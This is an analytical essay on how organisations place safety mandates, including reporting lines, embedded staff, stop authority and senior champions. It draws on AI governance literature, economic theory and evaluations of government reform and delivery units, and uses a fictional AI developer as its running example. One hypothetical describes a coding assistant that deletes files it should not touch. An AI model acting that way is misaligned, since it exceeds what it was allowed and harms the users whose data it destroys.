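# Where safety responsibility sits in an organisation and how it connects to operating teams

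## What it means to place a safety mandate, and why the place might matter

A safety mandate formally assigns a person or unit responsibility for preventing harm from an organisation's activities. Airlines, oil companies, hospitals, banks and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) issue such mandates. The people who hold them rarely do the hazardous work themselves, such as flying planes, drilling wells or training models. They have to influence those who do from wherever the organisation has placed them, which may be an office beside the chief executive, a desk in the engineering department, or a committee that meets once a quarter. Whether that position affects safety is an empirical question, and the evidence is scattered across evaluations of government reform, statistics on companies, accident inquiries, interviews with staff, and the short public record of AI developers.

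### Four choices at one company

Larkfield is a fictional AI developer. Its chief executive oversees a research division, which trains the models, and a product division, which turns them into services and sells them. These divisions are its operating teams, the teams that build, sell or deliver what an organisation offers. In public administration they are usually called line units. Larkfield also has a safety team of ten. The chief executive has to make four decisions about that team, and can make each one independently of the others.

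The team may or may not have a senior champion, a leader at or near the top who publicly backs the mandate and uses their time and authority to support it. A chief executive who praises the safety team at the annual meeting but never moves a launch date for it does not meet this definition.

The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. If a safety team reports to the head of product, the person whose launches it questions also writes its members' appraisals. The usual remedy is to make the team independent, so that it does not share the budget or targets of the people it checks, and they do not control its members' careers. Independence is a matter of degree, since a team that reports to the chief executive is free of the head of product's control but still subject to the company's revenue target.

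The chief executive must also decide how to connect the safety team to the operating teams. One option is a formal link, which is a written, recurring arrangement between a central unit and an operating team, such as a named contact, a joint review or a required sign-off. A closer connection is to use embedded staff, meaning safety staff who work daily inside an operating team, whoever they report to. Larkfield could seat six of its ten safety engineers among the product engineers and still let the chief executive decide their promotions.

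The last element is stop authority, the power to delay or halt a project or release without the consent of the team running it. Larkfield might let the safety lead delay a launch for up to a week and leave longer delays to the chief executive. AI developers often write such rules into a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which AI risks they test for, what they do at each level of risk, and who decides.

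A safety team can report to the chief executive and have no regular contact with the engineers, or sit among the engineers with a famous champion and no power to stop anything. The phrase "safety reports to the top" tends to blur these differences. Spink and Davis (2025), in *Designing AI Governance Structures*, list clear reporting lines, integration of key teams, senior champions and formal decision authority among the foundations of effective oversight. They write mainly for organisations that adopt AI, and they drew the list from a review of leading practice, without comparing results. They also cite a 2025 survey in which 77 per cent of organisations rated themselves capable of building responsible AI systems while 25 per cent had clearly designated roles for that work, so many have not yet decided where safety responsibility sits.

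### The three lines model

Large organisations commonly divide these duties using the three lines model. Operating teams, the first line, provide the product and own its risks. Specialists in risk, compliance or security, the second line, advise the operating teams, set rules and challenge their work. Internal audit, the third line, checks both and answers to the board. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020), a professional body, published the current version as *The IIA's Three Lines Model* and revised it in September 2024 to match the glossary of its new audit standards. The lines are roles and need not be departments, so one person may have duties in two of them.

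The IIA regards second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", even when a chief risk officer reports directly to the board, because their advice and challenge are part of how managers decide. Internal audit protects its independence by taking no management decisions. Halting a release is a management decision, so a safety team with the authority to halt one cannot be fully independent in the IIA's sense. Larkfield therefore needs two units if it wants both the power to stop a launch and a fully independent judgment of how the company handled it.

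Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, worked out how an AI company might adopt the scheme. Research leads and product managers would own the risks, a risk team would work alongside legal and compliance staff to support and challenge them, and internal auditors would report to the board. At the time neither the big technology companies nor the research labs seemed to use the model as such. Elsewhere it was standard: in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those familiar with the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Its popularity is weak evidence in its favour, and the crises that it failed to prevent are weak evidence against. Critics also complain of false security, since people who know that two other groups are checking may check less themselves. (A related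 worry, that appointing a risk officer makes everyone else less careful, has its own statistical literature.)

### Knowing about a problem and being able to act on it

Suppose a Larkfield engineer notices in March that a new coding assistant sometimes deletes files it shouldn't touch. A safety engineer at the next desk hears about it that week, when the problem is still easy to fix. But if the head of product writes her appraisal, she has a reason to accept the first reassuring answer. A safety office on another floor can object freely, because nobody in product controls its pay, but it doesn't hear about the problem until the release review in June, after the sales staff have promised the product to customers.

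Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, gives the fullest statement of this central trade-off. After he advised the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, congressional staff asked him how to design a safety organisation. He answered that it must be independent enough to challenge senior management, involved in everyday decisions such as granting waivers, informed by its own knowledge of how people really do the work, and informative, meaning able to turn that knowledge into changes. He added that these four requirements conflict. A place at the top of the organisation can by itself cut a safety unit off from operations and so leave it short of information.

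Woods proposes giving the safety unit funding that does not pass through headquarters and leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command. The unit should also have a substantial budget of its own for helping operating teams fix what it finds. Without that budget, he thinks, it can discourage a project but can't help when engineers ask, so they learn to avoid it. Woods argues for this design from accident reports and research on decision making. His argument is persuasive about why the job is hard, but less so about whether the remedy works. He also points out that the remedy requires leaders to pay for a group whose role is to question their decisions.

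Guidance that resembles an official standard tends to recommend both separation and communication, and to leave the reader to reconcile them. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends policies that separate the management of AI development from that of AI testing, so that testers can correct course independently. The preceding item recommends regular communication among everyone involved in managing AI risk.

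Economists have a vocabulary for the difference between holding a power and controlling the result. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use formal authority for the right to decide and real authority for effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try, at some cost in effort, to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks the project she likes best. An uninformed superior approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because on average his proposal is better for her than doing nothing. If neither has learned anything, no project goes ahead. The subordinate thus controls a share of decisions equal to

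(1 − E) × e

although he has no right to make any of them. Put invented numbers on Larkfield: the chief executive understands 20 per cent of proposed launches well enough to judge them, and the head of product understands 90 per cent. The head of product then effectively decides 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of launches, the chief executive decides 20 per cent, and the remaining 8 per cent go nowhere.

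Overload lowers E, because a superior with many matters to supervise can look into each one less. Urgency has a similar effect: the shorter the useful life of a product, the more cursory the superior's investigation and the likelier her rubber stamp. One might expect the authors to recommend that she look harder. But scrutiny has a price in their model. The subordinate chooses his effort so that

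(1 − E) × b = g′(e)

where b is his private benefit from getting his way and g′(e) is the cost to him of a little more effort. The more often the superior is informed and can overrule him, the less he gains from finding good projects, and the less he looks. Aghion and Tirole conclude that it pays a superior to take on more subordinates than she can properly supervise, since her overload assures them that their initiative will count. An arrangement that suits product development this well may suit safety badly.

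Aghion and Tirole note an exception to the rubber stamp in a footnote. Their result assumes that no proposal is worse for the superior than inaction. If some projects would do her real damage, and the subordinate can show proof that she is able to verify, she can withhold approval until he has ruled out the damaging ones, even if she does not know herself which ones they are. For Larkfield, this means that a required sign-off can be worth something even when the safety team knows less than the engineers, provided the sign-off demands evidence the team can check, such as a test it can rerun, rather than an engineer's assurance that the model behaved well.

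Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explain why an organisation might be content with a formal structure that doesn't work. They argue that organisations adopt many departments and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion treat these as the mark of a proper organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they improve the work. Safety programmes are among their examples, and they list safety departments among the units whose worth organisations judge by outside opinion. The adopted structure often fits the daily work poorly. Close inspection would expose the misfit, so managers keep inspection light, leave goals vague and let staff sort things out informally. The resulting gap between the formal structure and what staff do in practice is called decoupling.

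This can happen without anyone being cynical. Meyer and Rowan expect it most where outsiders find the output hard to appraise, and they include research and development units among their examples. Safety work fits that description closely, because a prevented harm leaves no trace. Their paper is theoretical and uses schools and hospitals to illustrate the argument, not to test it. The theory predicts that organisations in one industry will have similar formal structures but work very differently in practice. If that holds for AI developers, a chart that puts a safety team one step below the chief executive is poor evidence of what the team can do.

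### A worked example

Invented numbers make the trade-off easier to handle. Suppose Larkfield's work produces 100 correctable hazards a year. The share it corrects is the share the safety team notices in time multiplied by the share of those that somebody acts on.

| Where the team sits | Noticed | Acted on | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate office under the chief executive | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
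| Team under the head of product | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Embedded staff with a senior reporting line | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

The separate office hears of only 30 of the 100 hazards and gets 27 corrected. The team under the head of product hears of nearly all 100 but gets only 24 corrected. Staff who sit with the engineers but report to someone senior hear of slightly fewer hazards than the product team, and get a slightly smaller share of them corrected than the separate office does. They still get 56 corrected, about twice as many as either of the others.

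Because noticing and power to act are multiplied, the same increase corrects more hazards when it goes to the lower of the two. Raising the separate office's power to act from 0.9 to 1.0 adds three corrected hazards, while raising its noticing from 0.3 to 0.4 adds nine. A company whose safety office has strong authority but notices few hazards should therefore spend on links to the engineers before it spends on more stop authority. The team under the head of product should instead get more power to act first, since another 0.1 of action adds eight corrected hazards and another 0.1 of noticing adds three.

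The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the organisation chart fixes the two shares and that neither affects the other. That assumption is doubtful, because there are reasons to think the shares interact.

Embedding can make safety staff less willing to object. One criticism of the three lines model that Schuett collects is that second-line staff sit too close to the people who make the profits and adopt their attitude to risk. Meyer and Rowan suggest a further reason: where formal rules do not fit the work, an organisation values people who get along with others and settle matters informally. This would favour an embedded safety engineer who is well liked over one who is about to block a launch. If such pressures cut the share acted on from 0.8 to 0.4, embedded staff correct 28 hazards, one more than the separate office.

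Giving a safety team more seniority can reduce what it gets to see. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains by passing on what he knows to his superior if β, the fraction of his preferred payoff he can expect when she imposes her own choice, is greater than e, his own chance of being informed. If β is smaller than e, he does better to keep quiet. The condition is hard for expert teams to meet, because the more a team knows, the closer its interests must be to the superior's before it has a reason to talk. In the same model, an agent whom nobody can overrule always benefits from a better-informed superior, though Aghion and Tirole doubt that this holds in richer versions. By this reasoning, Larkfield's engineers may tell an adviser things they would keep from somebody with the power to halt their release. The safety team may not realise that anything is missing. A critic quoted by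 Schuett observes that second-line staff can fail to recognise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them.

If engineers hide problems and the share of hazards noticed falls from 0.7 to 0.3, embedded staff with a senior reporting line correct 24 hazards, no more than the team under the head of product. Smaller declines in both noticing and correcting have much the same effect. If embedded staff notice half the hazards and get half of those corrected, the total is 25. The combined arrangement keeps its advantage only if embedded staff remain willing to press for corrections and engineers keep talking to them, and the reporting structure can't guarantee either.

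Hazards also differ in severity. The problems that a team most wants to hide, and that an embedded engineer finds most awkward to press, are likely to be the ones that cost the most to fix. Larkfield could correct 56 of 100 hazards and still miss the five most serious. The example also leaves out the cost of stopping harmless launches, which the head of product would raise first.

### Safety mandates and reform mandates

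Governments have long given people a mandate, usually for reform, and senior backing to change how others work. A delivery unit, for example, is a small team near a head of government that tracks a few priorities and intervenes when ministries fall behind. It succeeds when it gets ministries to do something, or to do it sooner.

Reform of this kind depends on cooperation. In *Public Sector Institutional Reform*, a guide for aid agencies working in developing countries, Joshi and Carter (2015) describe it as an attempt to change the incentives and norms that shape behaviour inside public bodies, as well as their formal structures. They recommend building political support and local ownership, engaging leaders and networks widely, and starting from what already exists. They also warn reformers against adopting an institution's form without its function, a problem Meyer and Rowan call decoupling.

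A safety team usually needs to cooperate with operating teams. Engineers who trust it bring it problems early, and Woods's empty gun is a complaint about safety units that cannot help. But sometimes it must refuse to cooperate and hold a launch that the product division wants, even when the division disputes the reason and the company is short of time or money. A reform unit that keeps every ministry on its side may be doing its job superbly, but when a safety team has never upset an operating team, outsiders cannot tell whether it had little to object to or has stopped objecting.

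This limits what the government evidence can show about AI developers. It is relevant to senior champions and formal links, where the tasks overlap, but offers almost nothing on stop authority. Even on government reform, the evidence is thin. Joshi and Carter report little rigorous evidence on which reforms work and why. The literature they reviewed consists largely of individual success stories, along with failures that writers blame on not following the recommended approach. None of the studies found that a reform effort had done harm, which Joshi and Carter attribute to how the literature is produced. Reformers struggle to trace an improvement in public services to a particular intervention. Measurement is harder for a safety team, whose best result may be an accident that did not happen. Reform evaluations may show whether backing from the top gets ministries to do more, but they are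 much less likely to show whether a unit will hold a launch against the wishes of people whose help it needs the following week.

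## Evaluations of government reform programmes

Aid agencies and research institutes have compared many government reforms to find out why some worked. They often credit ownership, by which they mean that a government wants a reform and treats it as its own project, whoever pays for it. Ownership is broader than support from a senior champion, since a whole ministry can want a reform that its minister ignores. The evaluations tend not to distinguish the two, which makes their findings harder to apply to a single chief executive.

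### Aid-funded reform in many countries

The World Bank's *Public Sector Reform* (2008) is the broadest of these evaluations. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, which reports to the board rather than to the managers who make the loans, assembled data on more than 460 projects going back to 1990, studied 19 countries in depth and visited six of them. It focused on loans and advice between 1999 and 2006, and judged success largely by whether a country's score rose in the Country Policy and Institutional Assessment, a set of ratings the Bank itself produces.

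Reform often seemed to work. More than 80 per cent of middle-income borrowers and 69 per cent of low-income ones improved, but the type of reform mattered a good deal. Tax administration improved in more than three-quarters of the countries with investment projects in it, and financial management improved in about two-thirds of those that borrowed for it. Civil service reform, which changes how a government hires, pays, promotes and organises its staff, led to improvement in fewer than half.

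Finance ministries are a likely reason for the gap. The World Bank credits the tax projects' success partly to strong government ownership, particularly by ministries of finance, and fiscal crises often drove governments to ask for help with their budgets. A finance minister short of money has a strong reason to push a reform that raises revenue. Civil service reform often meant cutting jobs and adjusting pay, which the evaluators considered politically unrealistic, and no ministry had as clear an interest in completing it.

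But the Bank also knew much less about civil services than about financial management. It did less than a quarter as much analysis and advice on them, and in most of the countries studied it did not do this work before the loan. The evaluators thought weak diagnosis and the political difficulty of the task both contributed to the poor results. The two kinds of reform therefore differed in who wanted them, how well anyone understood the problem and how many people stood to lose, and success rates alone can't show how much each difference mattered. The review team (Webb, de Asis and colleagues, 2008) emphasised six factors for civil service reform: good diagnosis, opportunism in choosing what to support, realistic expectations, a suitable mix of loans, tangible indicators of success, and coordination among donors; they did not include a senior champion.

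Ownership is also hard to observe before a reform's outcome is known. In their reply to the evaluation, the Bank's managers mentioned one early indicator, which is whether a government takes the agreed steps before the Bank's board approves the loan. The equivalent at Larkfield would be for the chief executive to give the safety team its budget, and move a launch date at its request, before announcing the mandate to the staff.

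Anticorruption commissions are the review's closest equivalent to a safety office, because their job is to find fault with other parts of government. They rarely succeeded. The World Bank found that the commissions and the accompanying laws often lacked support from political elites and the courts, and it recommended making them the main priority only in countries with strong political will and an adequate judiciary. Indirect measures such as simpler procedures and online services had some success. They gave officials fewer chances to take bribes and did not depend on a new body prevailing against a minister. A safety team with weak backing may likewise do better by changing the work itself, if the hazard allows it.

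The *Summary Report of the Public Sector Governance Reform Evaluation* (2013) is a smaller and closer study, covering reforms from 2001 to 2010 in Bosnia and Herzegovina, Cambodia, Indonesia, Mozambique and Uganda. The UK's Department for International Development (DFID) managed the evaluation with the Swedish and Irish aid agencies. Consultants carried out the case studies and a literature review, and Mark Turner, an independent academic, wrote the synthesis, drawing partly on his own reflections. He had to rely heavily on judgement because few projects had done much monitoring, and those that did any mostly counted outputs.

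Civil service reform projects improved technical skills, but DFID found it highly questionable whether they improved services or gave value for money. Reforms of individual organisations sometimes succeeded, but opposition and complexity hindered attempts to change a whole civil service.

Indonesia's effort to coordinate its government's work on poverty was the most successful of the projects at the centre of government, and the report gives strong government leadership as the main reason. It also notes that nobody knew what the two poverty programmes had achieved. "Success" here means that ministries worked together better. Leadership may well explain that, but the evidence doesn't cover the effects on poor people. In Uganda, a new system for monitoring government performance began slowly because it was too complicated. A simpler version with government backing then made some progress, though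 it still depended on donors' money. The simpler design and the backing came together, so either could explain the progress.

Projects with national audit agencies were the most successful group in the evaluation. Like safety staff, auditors examine other people's work and report what is wrong with it. DFID associates their success with strong leadership and government support, popular support, a clear legal basis, the authority to set their own staff's terms of employment, and comparison with international standards. Technical competence was necessary but not enough. The legal basis and control over staff terms are forms of independence, and resemble what Woods proposed for safety units. The list also includes government support, which suggests that a legally independent body can still need goodwill from the people it audits. Audit agencies also had an easier task than most reformers, because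 they are separate organisations with standard, clearly defined work. Corruption remained a major problem in all five countries.

Reported success rates depend heavily on what people count. DFID's 2010 internal review gave civil service reform a performance score of 60 per cent, the lowest of any part of its governance work. A 2012 World Bank working paper, also cited in the donors' evaluation, put the success rate for public sector reform more broadly at about 75 per cent. That figure includes every operation rated moderately satisfactory or better, a rating a project can earn even if the country's civil service changes little.

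### Four British reforms and one failure

*Civil Service Reform in the Real World* (Panchamia and Thomas, 2014) compares four British reforms in enough detail to show what a champion does. Averages across countries show little of this. Panchamia and Thomas, who worked for the Institute for Government, a London research institute, chose reforms that senior officials already regarded as more or less successful. They interviewed 34 people who had taken part in reforms across the civil service and 21 who had helped change individual departments. They counted a reform as a success if its benefits outlasted the leaders and units that introduced it.

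The most ambitious of these programmes was Next Steps, which began in 1986. Robin Ibbs, efficiency adviser to Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher, wanted to know why earlier reforms had changed so little. A small team under Kate Jenkins spent 90 days on the question, carrying out more than 150 interviews and testing its ideas on a group of permanent secretaries, the officials who run government departments. The team proposed moving at least three-quarters of civil servants from ministries into agencies, each with its own chief executive, and keeping a small core to advise ministers.

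The Treasury, which controls public spending, feared that agencies would be expensive and hard to restrain. It stopped cooperating in the summer of 1987, and both its minister, Nigel Lawson, and its top official campaigned to block publication. Several of Thatcher's closest advisers urged her to compromise significantly. She refused, and the dispute delayed the report by a year. Lawson dropped his opposition once he decided that agencies could be a step towards privatisation.

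Thatcher then wanted a permanent secretary to run the project and answer directly to her. Peter Kemp, a Treasury official, got the job, the rank and a unit of about ten people. Panchamia and Thomas conclude that rank alone would not have been enough. Kemp was abrasive, and he relied on Robin Butler, the Cabinet Secretary and most senior civil servant, to smooth over disputes and get him meetings with the prime minister. Thatcher gave the reform little time, but she made it clear that she would not tolerate continued opposition, and Kemp could use that implied threat against officials of his own rank. By May 1991 there were 50 agencies employing half the civil service, and by 1997 the share had passed 75 per cent.

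Next Steps is the clearest example in these evaluations of what only a senior champion can do. The prime minister overruled a ministry that could have stopped the reform. She made a few decisions at the right moment, and others did most of the daily work.

The formal links between ministries and agencies worked less well. Each agency had a framework agreement with its parent department that set out its objectives, performance targets and resources. These agreements clarified what an agency was for, but policy staff in London and delivery staff in the regions drifted further apart, the opposite of what the reformers intended. A review in 1991 found that nobody in the departments was responsible for looking after the agencies, and proposed a senior departmental sponsor for each one. Departments never made much use of these sponsors. When the home secretary sacked the head of the prisons agency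 after a series of escapes, it turned out that the division of responsibility between minister and chief executive was still unclear. A safety framework that assigns duties on paper could fail in the same way, and people would probably discover this after something had gone seriously wrong.

Another of the four reforms, *Bringing In and Bringing On Talent*, ran from 1999 to 2002 and aimed to bring more outsiders, women and people from ethnic minorities into the senior civil service. Politicians did little to champion it because they thought it a management matter. Richard Wilson, then Cabinet Secretary, put David Omand, who ran the Home Office, in charge of it. All the permanent secretaries could help shape the plan, and their departments then chose the measures that suited them from a menu. Staff soon noticed that people with outside experience were getting promotions that others had expected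 to get. Women's share of senior posts rose from 17.8 per cent in 1998 to 26.4 per cent in 2003.

That is a better measure than most in these studies, but it doesn't show how much the reform added. The organisers deliberately built on what departments were already doing, so some of the increase would have happened anyway. The case suggests that a reform can manage with little support from the very top when the heads of the line units helped write it and have few objections.

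The Capability Reviews of 2005 to 2012 relied on one person far more. Gus O'Donnell, Wilson's successor but one, sent in teams that included outsiders to assess how well each department was led and managed. He published the scores, chaired the follow-up meetings himself and raised the results in permanent secretaries' annual appraisals. In terms of the organisation chart, he used his place in their reporting line to make the reviews matter. Officials who had opposed league tables were soon converting their ratings into totals to see where they stood. By the end of 2009 the government reported that departments had dealt with 95 per cent of the areas in urgent need of improvement. Outside evaluators were positive too, although they noted the lack of any clear, observable connection between the reviews and a better ability to deliver. (The remaining case joined a system of public targets to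 the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, one of the delivery units that have a literature of their own.)

Panchamia and Thomas conclude that a reform needs a committed senior leader to get started, but that a reform people identify with a single leader tends to end when that leader leaves. They cite the Capability Reviews, which the government's 2012 reform plan dropped after O'Donnell left in December 2011.

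The dates fit this account only loosely. The reviews lost most of their force in 2010, while O'Donnell was still Cabinet Secretary, when departments began to assess themselves without published scores or, in most cases, outside reviewers. By then the economic crisis and a new coalition government occupied him, and the new ministers disliked anything resembling their predecessors' system of central control. Money was short, and departments had learned how to answer the reviews' questions. Dependence on one person probably made the reviews more vulnerable, but they might have faded under a wider group of leaders too. The case does show that a champion can stay in the job but stop spending time on the mandate, and that an organisation chart would not record the change.

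The one failed reform in the comparison was the Centre for Management and Policy Studies, which opened in 1999 to improve training for senior civil servants. It failed although it was a much more modest project than Next Steps and met a friendlier reception. Its director was enthusiastic, but he had not taken part in the original analysis and had few connections in government. Wilson was formally responsible for the centre but paid it little attention because he was busy with other initiatives.

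Wilson was sponsoring the talent reform in the same period. The two projects had the same senior sponsor and similar subject matter, but only one prospered, so his title cannot explain the difference. It might come from how much attention he gave each project, the quality of the two plans, or Omand's standing among his fellow permanent secretaries. Anyone assessing a safety team's backing would want to know how often the chief executive has dealt with its problems in the past six months, as well as who it reports to.

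### Sponsors and line managers in Ireland

Even with a champion at the top, a reform still has to go through middle managers. *Evaluation of the Goal Programme for Public Service Reform and Innovation* (Boyle, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2019) gives the best account of their role. The Goal Programme ran nine reform projects in Ireland and Northern Ireland between 2016 and 2019, with about €10 million from the Atlantic Philanthropies, a private foundation. The Centre for Effective Services, a non-profit, worked alongside civil servants on each project. Every project had a sponsor near the top of a department and a lead official who did much of the organising.

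The evaluators distinguish between sponsors' symbolic and practical roles. Symbolically, a sponsor's name gave a project status and credibility. The practical role included behaving in the way the reform asked of everyone else. In projects that crossed departmental boundaries, sponsors could also release team members from their ordinary duties, which the evaluators thought could be crucial. The practical role places a burden on the sponsor, because someone else then has to do the ordinary work.

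In Ireland the foundation, the centre and four departments also signed a memorandum of understanding, which set out the programme's purpose, outcomes, funding and governance. Participants valued it because it recorded what each side expected of the other, and it was described as a "safety net". This is compatible with the British comparison, where officials called formal governance a waste of time and Panchamia and Thomas judged it of marginal relevance to success. The British officials were tired of reporting repeatedly to boards and committees, whereas the Irish participants agreed the terms at the start and were then left to work. An AI developer could reasonably want a short written agreement between its safety team and each product team without wanting a monthly committee to oversee it.

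Neither the sponsors nor the memorandum guaranteed support from line managers. One project leader said that some members of a cross-agency team had so little engagement from their managers that the work was effectively voluntary and had to be fitted around their other tasks. Boyle and colleagues found that cooperation between departments had improved only modestly, and that managers' support varied between organisations. The sponsor of a reform is often not the person who assigns a team member's daily work. Embedded safety staff would face the same difficulty if a product manager controlled their daily tasks, even if the chief executive supported them.

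The youth mental health project went furthest in testing what a sponsor can achieve. Its sponsor brought together staff from several agencies and left them alone to develop their own ideas, knowing that his superiors might not like the result. The staff recommended pooling the agencies' resources in one unit, under a previously unused provision of a 1997 law that allows officials to take responsibility across departments. The sponsor could protect the team while it developed its ideas, but he could not give it authority over other agencies' money. When the evaluation ended, discussions with the attorney general's office and about accountability were still going on, and the government had not decided whether to proceed.

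Handing a project over to the people who would have to run it was also difficult. A reform of funding for youth services began in one department's reform unit and then had to move to the unit that managed the funds. The project's leader saw this move as a threat to the project's survival. In the mental health project, the staff who had carried out the first phase moved on, and progress suffered.

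It is hard to tell how successful the programme was. The evaluators judged it against six short-term outcomes, such as whether staff worked in new ways, and relied mainly on what participants told them. They interviewed 48 people, most of them involved in the projects, including five of the eight sponsors. At a workshop in October 2018, participants rated progress from 1 to 4, and the evaluators subtracted the number of low ratings from the number of high ones. Successful implementation of large reform projects scored highest, at +27, and learning across the Irish border scored lowest, at −16. But the evaluators also reported that delays made it hard to draw firm conclusions about whether the new ways of working had become established. The Centre for Effective Services, which ran the programme, also commissioned the evaluation. That need not have biased it, and the low score for cross-border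 learning suggests that people felt free to criticise, but participants had little reason to say that their own work had failed.

### Whether the champions made the difference

These evaluations contain a good deal of testimony in favour of senior champions, but little evidence that could have shown it to be wrong.

A large part of the problem is how researchers select cases. Panchamia and Thomas picked their four main cases because people thought them successful. Suppose that 80 of 100 reforms have a champion, but champions make no difference and a quarter of reforms succeed either way. Then 20 of the 25 successes will have had a champion. Researchers who study only the successes may conclude that champions are essential, because they never see the 60 reforms that failed despite having one. Adding a failed case helps, as Panchamia and Thomas evidently realised, but one isn't enough to estimate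 how often reforms with champions succeed. The donors' evaluation is better in this respect because it includes many disappointing projects, though it doesn't report how many of those had strong leaders.

Even a book about success includes reforms that failed despite having champions. In 1995 Michael Heseltine became deputy prime minister, took charge of public service reform and pushed for a scheme to compare agencies' performance. The Treasury and the agencies resisted, and the scheme never became well established. In 2008, officials tried to extend the Capability Reviews by helping departments fix the weaknesses the reviews had exposed. Participants praised the pilot projects. But the team had no money to offer, departments had to pay for the help themselves, and the effort faded while O'Donnell was still personally committed to the reviews.

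Panchamia and Thomas attribute the second failure to the extension's lack of a sufficiently influential advocate. Perhaps it did lack one, but the theory will fit any result if the country's most senior civil servant counts as a strong champion when the reviews flourish and the lack of a strong champion explains why their extension failed. Joshi and Carter found failures explained the same way in the wider literature. Budget would have been a simpler explanation, and Woods's argument about safety units would lead one to expect it.

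Hindsight affects the scoring as well. For each phase of a reform, the authors rated its ambition from 1 to 4 and its surroundings from −1 for very supportive to +1 for very constraining. They added the two to get a "degree of challenge" between 0 and 5, so a reform with an ambition of 2 and very supportive surroundings scored 1. They then rated leadership as 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent sufficient for a challenge of that size. These ratings are nearly circular as evidence that leadership causes success, because the authors already knew which phases had gone well when they rated the leadership. The method is still a sensible way to organise a discussion, and it recognises that hard reforms need more backing than easy ones.

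Thomas had developed and run the Capability Reviews and had been interim head of the Prime Minister's Delivery Unit, so he was assessing two reforms that he had helped to lead. These roles gave him access and knowledge that an outsider would lack, and his account is frank about failures. He later joined the team that evaluated the Goal Programme, which makes the British and Irish studies less independent of each other than they look.

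A champion's support for a reform can be partly invented, even while the reform is under way. John Major, who succeeded Thatcher in 1990, had never shown much interest in Next Steps. He cared about his own programme for improving public services, the Citizen's Charter. Richard Mottram, who had taken over from Kemp, spent much of his time explaining how the two fitted together. According to an official whom Panchamia and Thomas interviewed, this created an impression that the prime minister was "fantastically interested" in the reform, and reluctant permanent secretaries stayed on board. The impression had much of the effect that real interest would have had. Creating such an impression may be good tactics, but it makes interviews a poor way to find out what a champion contributed, since interviewees may have shared the false impression.

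The champion label also tends to go to one person when the record shows many. Ibbs ordered the review that led to Next Steps, Jenkins ran it, and a group of permanent secretaries helped to shape it. Kemp built the agencies, Butler protected him, and a parliamentary committee that could have wrecked the reform became a friendly critic. Butler and Kemp also persuaded the opposition party to keep it. The reform might have failed if any one of several people had been missing, which is a reason to doubt accounts that credit Thatcher. Boyle and colleagues also recommend encouraging leadership at every level, including among middle managers, over relying on direction from the top. Their advice rests on much the same kind of interviews as the champion theory, so it deserves similar caution, though it fits the finding that projects struggled where line managers took no interest.

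The claim that champions matter is most convincing where a senior person took a specific decision, at a known time, against the wishes of people who could otherwise have blocked the reform. Thatcher's refusal to compromise with the Treasury and O'Donnell's insistence that every department accept a review both meet that test. In both cases, though, the champion wanted the change and other people bore most of the burden, whereas a chief executive who lets a safety team delay a launch gives up something he or she wanted.

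## Comparisons of central delivery units

Margaret Thatcher backed Next Steps with a few well-timed decisions, whereas a delivery unit makes a leader's backing routine. Enough governments have set up these units for researchers to compare those that lasted with those that didn't. In Punjab, Pakistan, economists have measured the effect of one part of the method.

The leader first picks a handful of results, such as shorter waits for surgery, and the unit sets a measure and a target for each. Ministries then send in figures, and the unit's analysts check each week whether services are improving as fast as planned. The analysts also visit the places where the public uses these services. The leader periodically chairs a "stocktake", a meeting where ministers and officials review the figures and try to remove obstacles. When progress slips, the unit investigates and works out a recovery plan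 with the ministry.

### Gold's six conditions

In *Tracking delivery*, a 2017 report for the Institute for Government, Gold compared a wide range of central delivery units. She interviewed officials who had worked in them and the consultants and sponsors who had helped set them up. About 25 countries then had a unit supporting the head of government, and more than half of the existing national and regional units had been created in the previous two years. Eight had closed since 2014, including those in Australia, Chile, Wales and Tanzania, and a handful of others continued without much backing. Gold paid as much attention to closed units as to surviving ones, which avoided a fault of many studies of senior champions, that they look mainly at successes.

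She drew six conditions for success from the comparison, and for each she describes units that came to grief without it.

| Condition | What happened where it was missing |
|---|---|
| Strong, visible political backing | Australian departments answered the unit's requests slowly once they believed it lacked the prime minister's support |
| A narrow remit | Jordan's first unit tracked so many projects that it became a project management office |
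| An office close to the leader | Staff of Tanzania's unit could face a drive of an hour or more to the president's office |
| Suitable staff, structure and leadership | Sierra Leone's first unit had five senior advisers, who sometimes resented dealing with junior ministry staff |
| Ownership shared across government | Dutch ministries gave the central unit little access to useful performance data |
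| Regular review of the unit's own work | Australia's unit gradually lost its ability to adapt to new prime ministers |

The first condition probably drives several of the others. A delivery unit's influence comes from the leader, and civil servants quickly notice when it fades. Speaking of having the prime minister's ear, a former member of the British unit told Gold, "As soon as people suspect that you don't, then it's over". A leader who loses interest cancels stocktakes and lets the unit's office move across town, and then good staff leave. An observer would count three missing conditions, all caused by the leader's loss of interest.

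Closure is also a poor measure of failure. New governments in Chile, Mongolia and the Netherlands scrapped their predecessors' units soon after taking power, and they might have done so however well the units worked. Most of the people Gold interviewed had worked in delivery units or helped to create them, so they had some reason to blame a bad set-up before blaming the method.

Her warning signs are still useful because outsiders can observe them. In South Africa's Western Cape, the premier held a stocktake every two months and never rescheduled it. In Maryland, a new governor's administration delegated the meetings to his deputy, who held them irregularly. At Larkfield, a record of how many safety reviews the chief executive had attended, postponed or delegated would show fading support long before the organisation chart changed.

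The most serious failure Gold describes was a safety failure. An Australian home insulation programme, part of an economic stimulus package, made headlines in 2010 after four workers died in separate incidents. The Cabinet Implementation Unit had been reporting on the programme to the prime minister and cabinet monthly and quarterly, but neither it nor a second body overseeing the stimulus had warned of problems in the design or the early work. A royal commission later found that every colour-coded report before the programme's second phase had rated it green, which the commission's head called "astounding".

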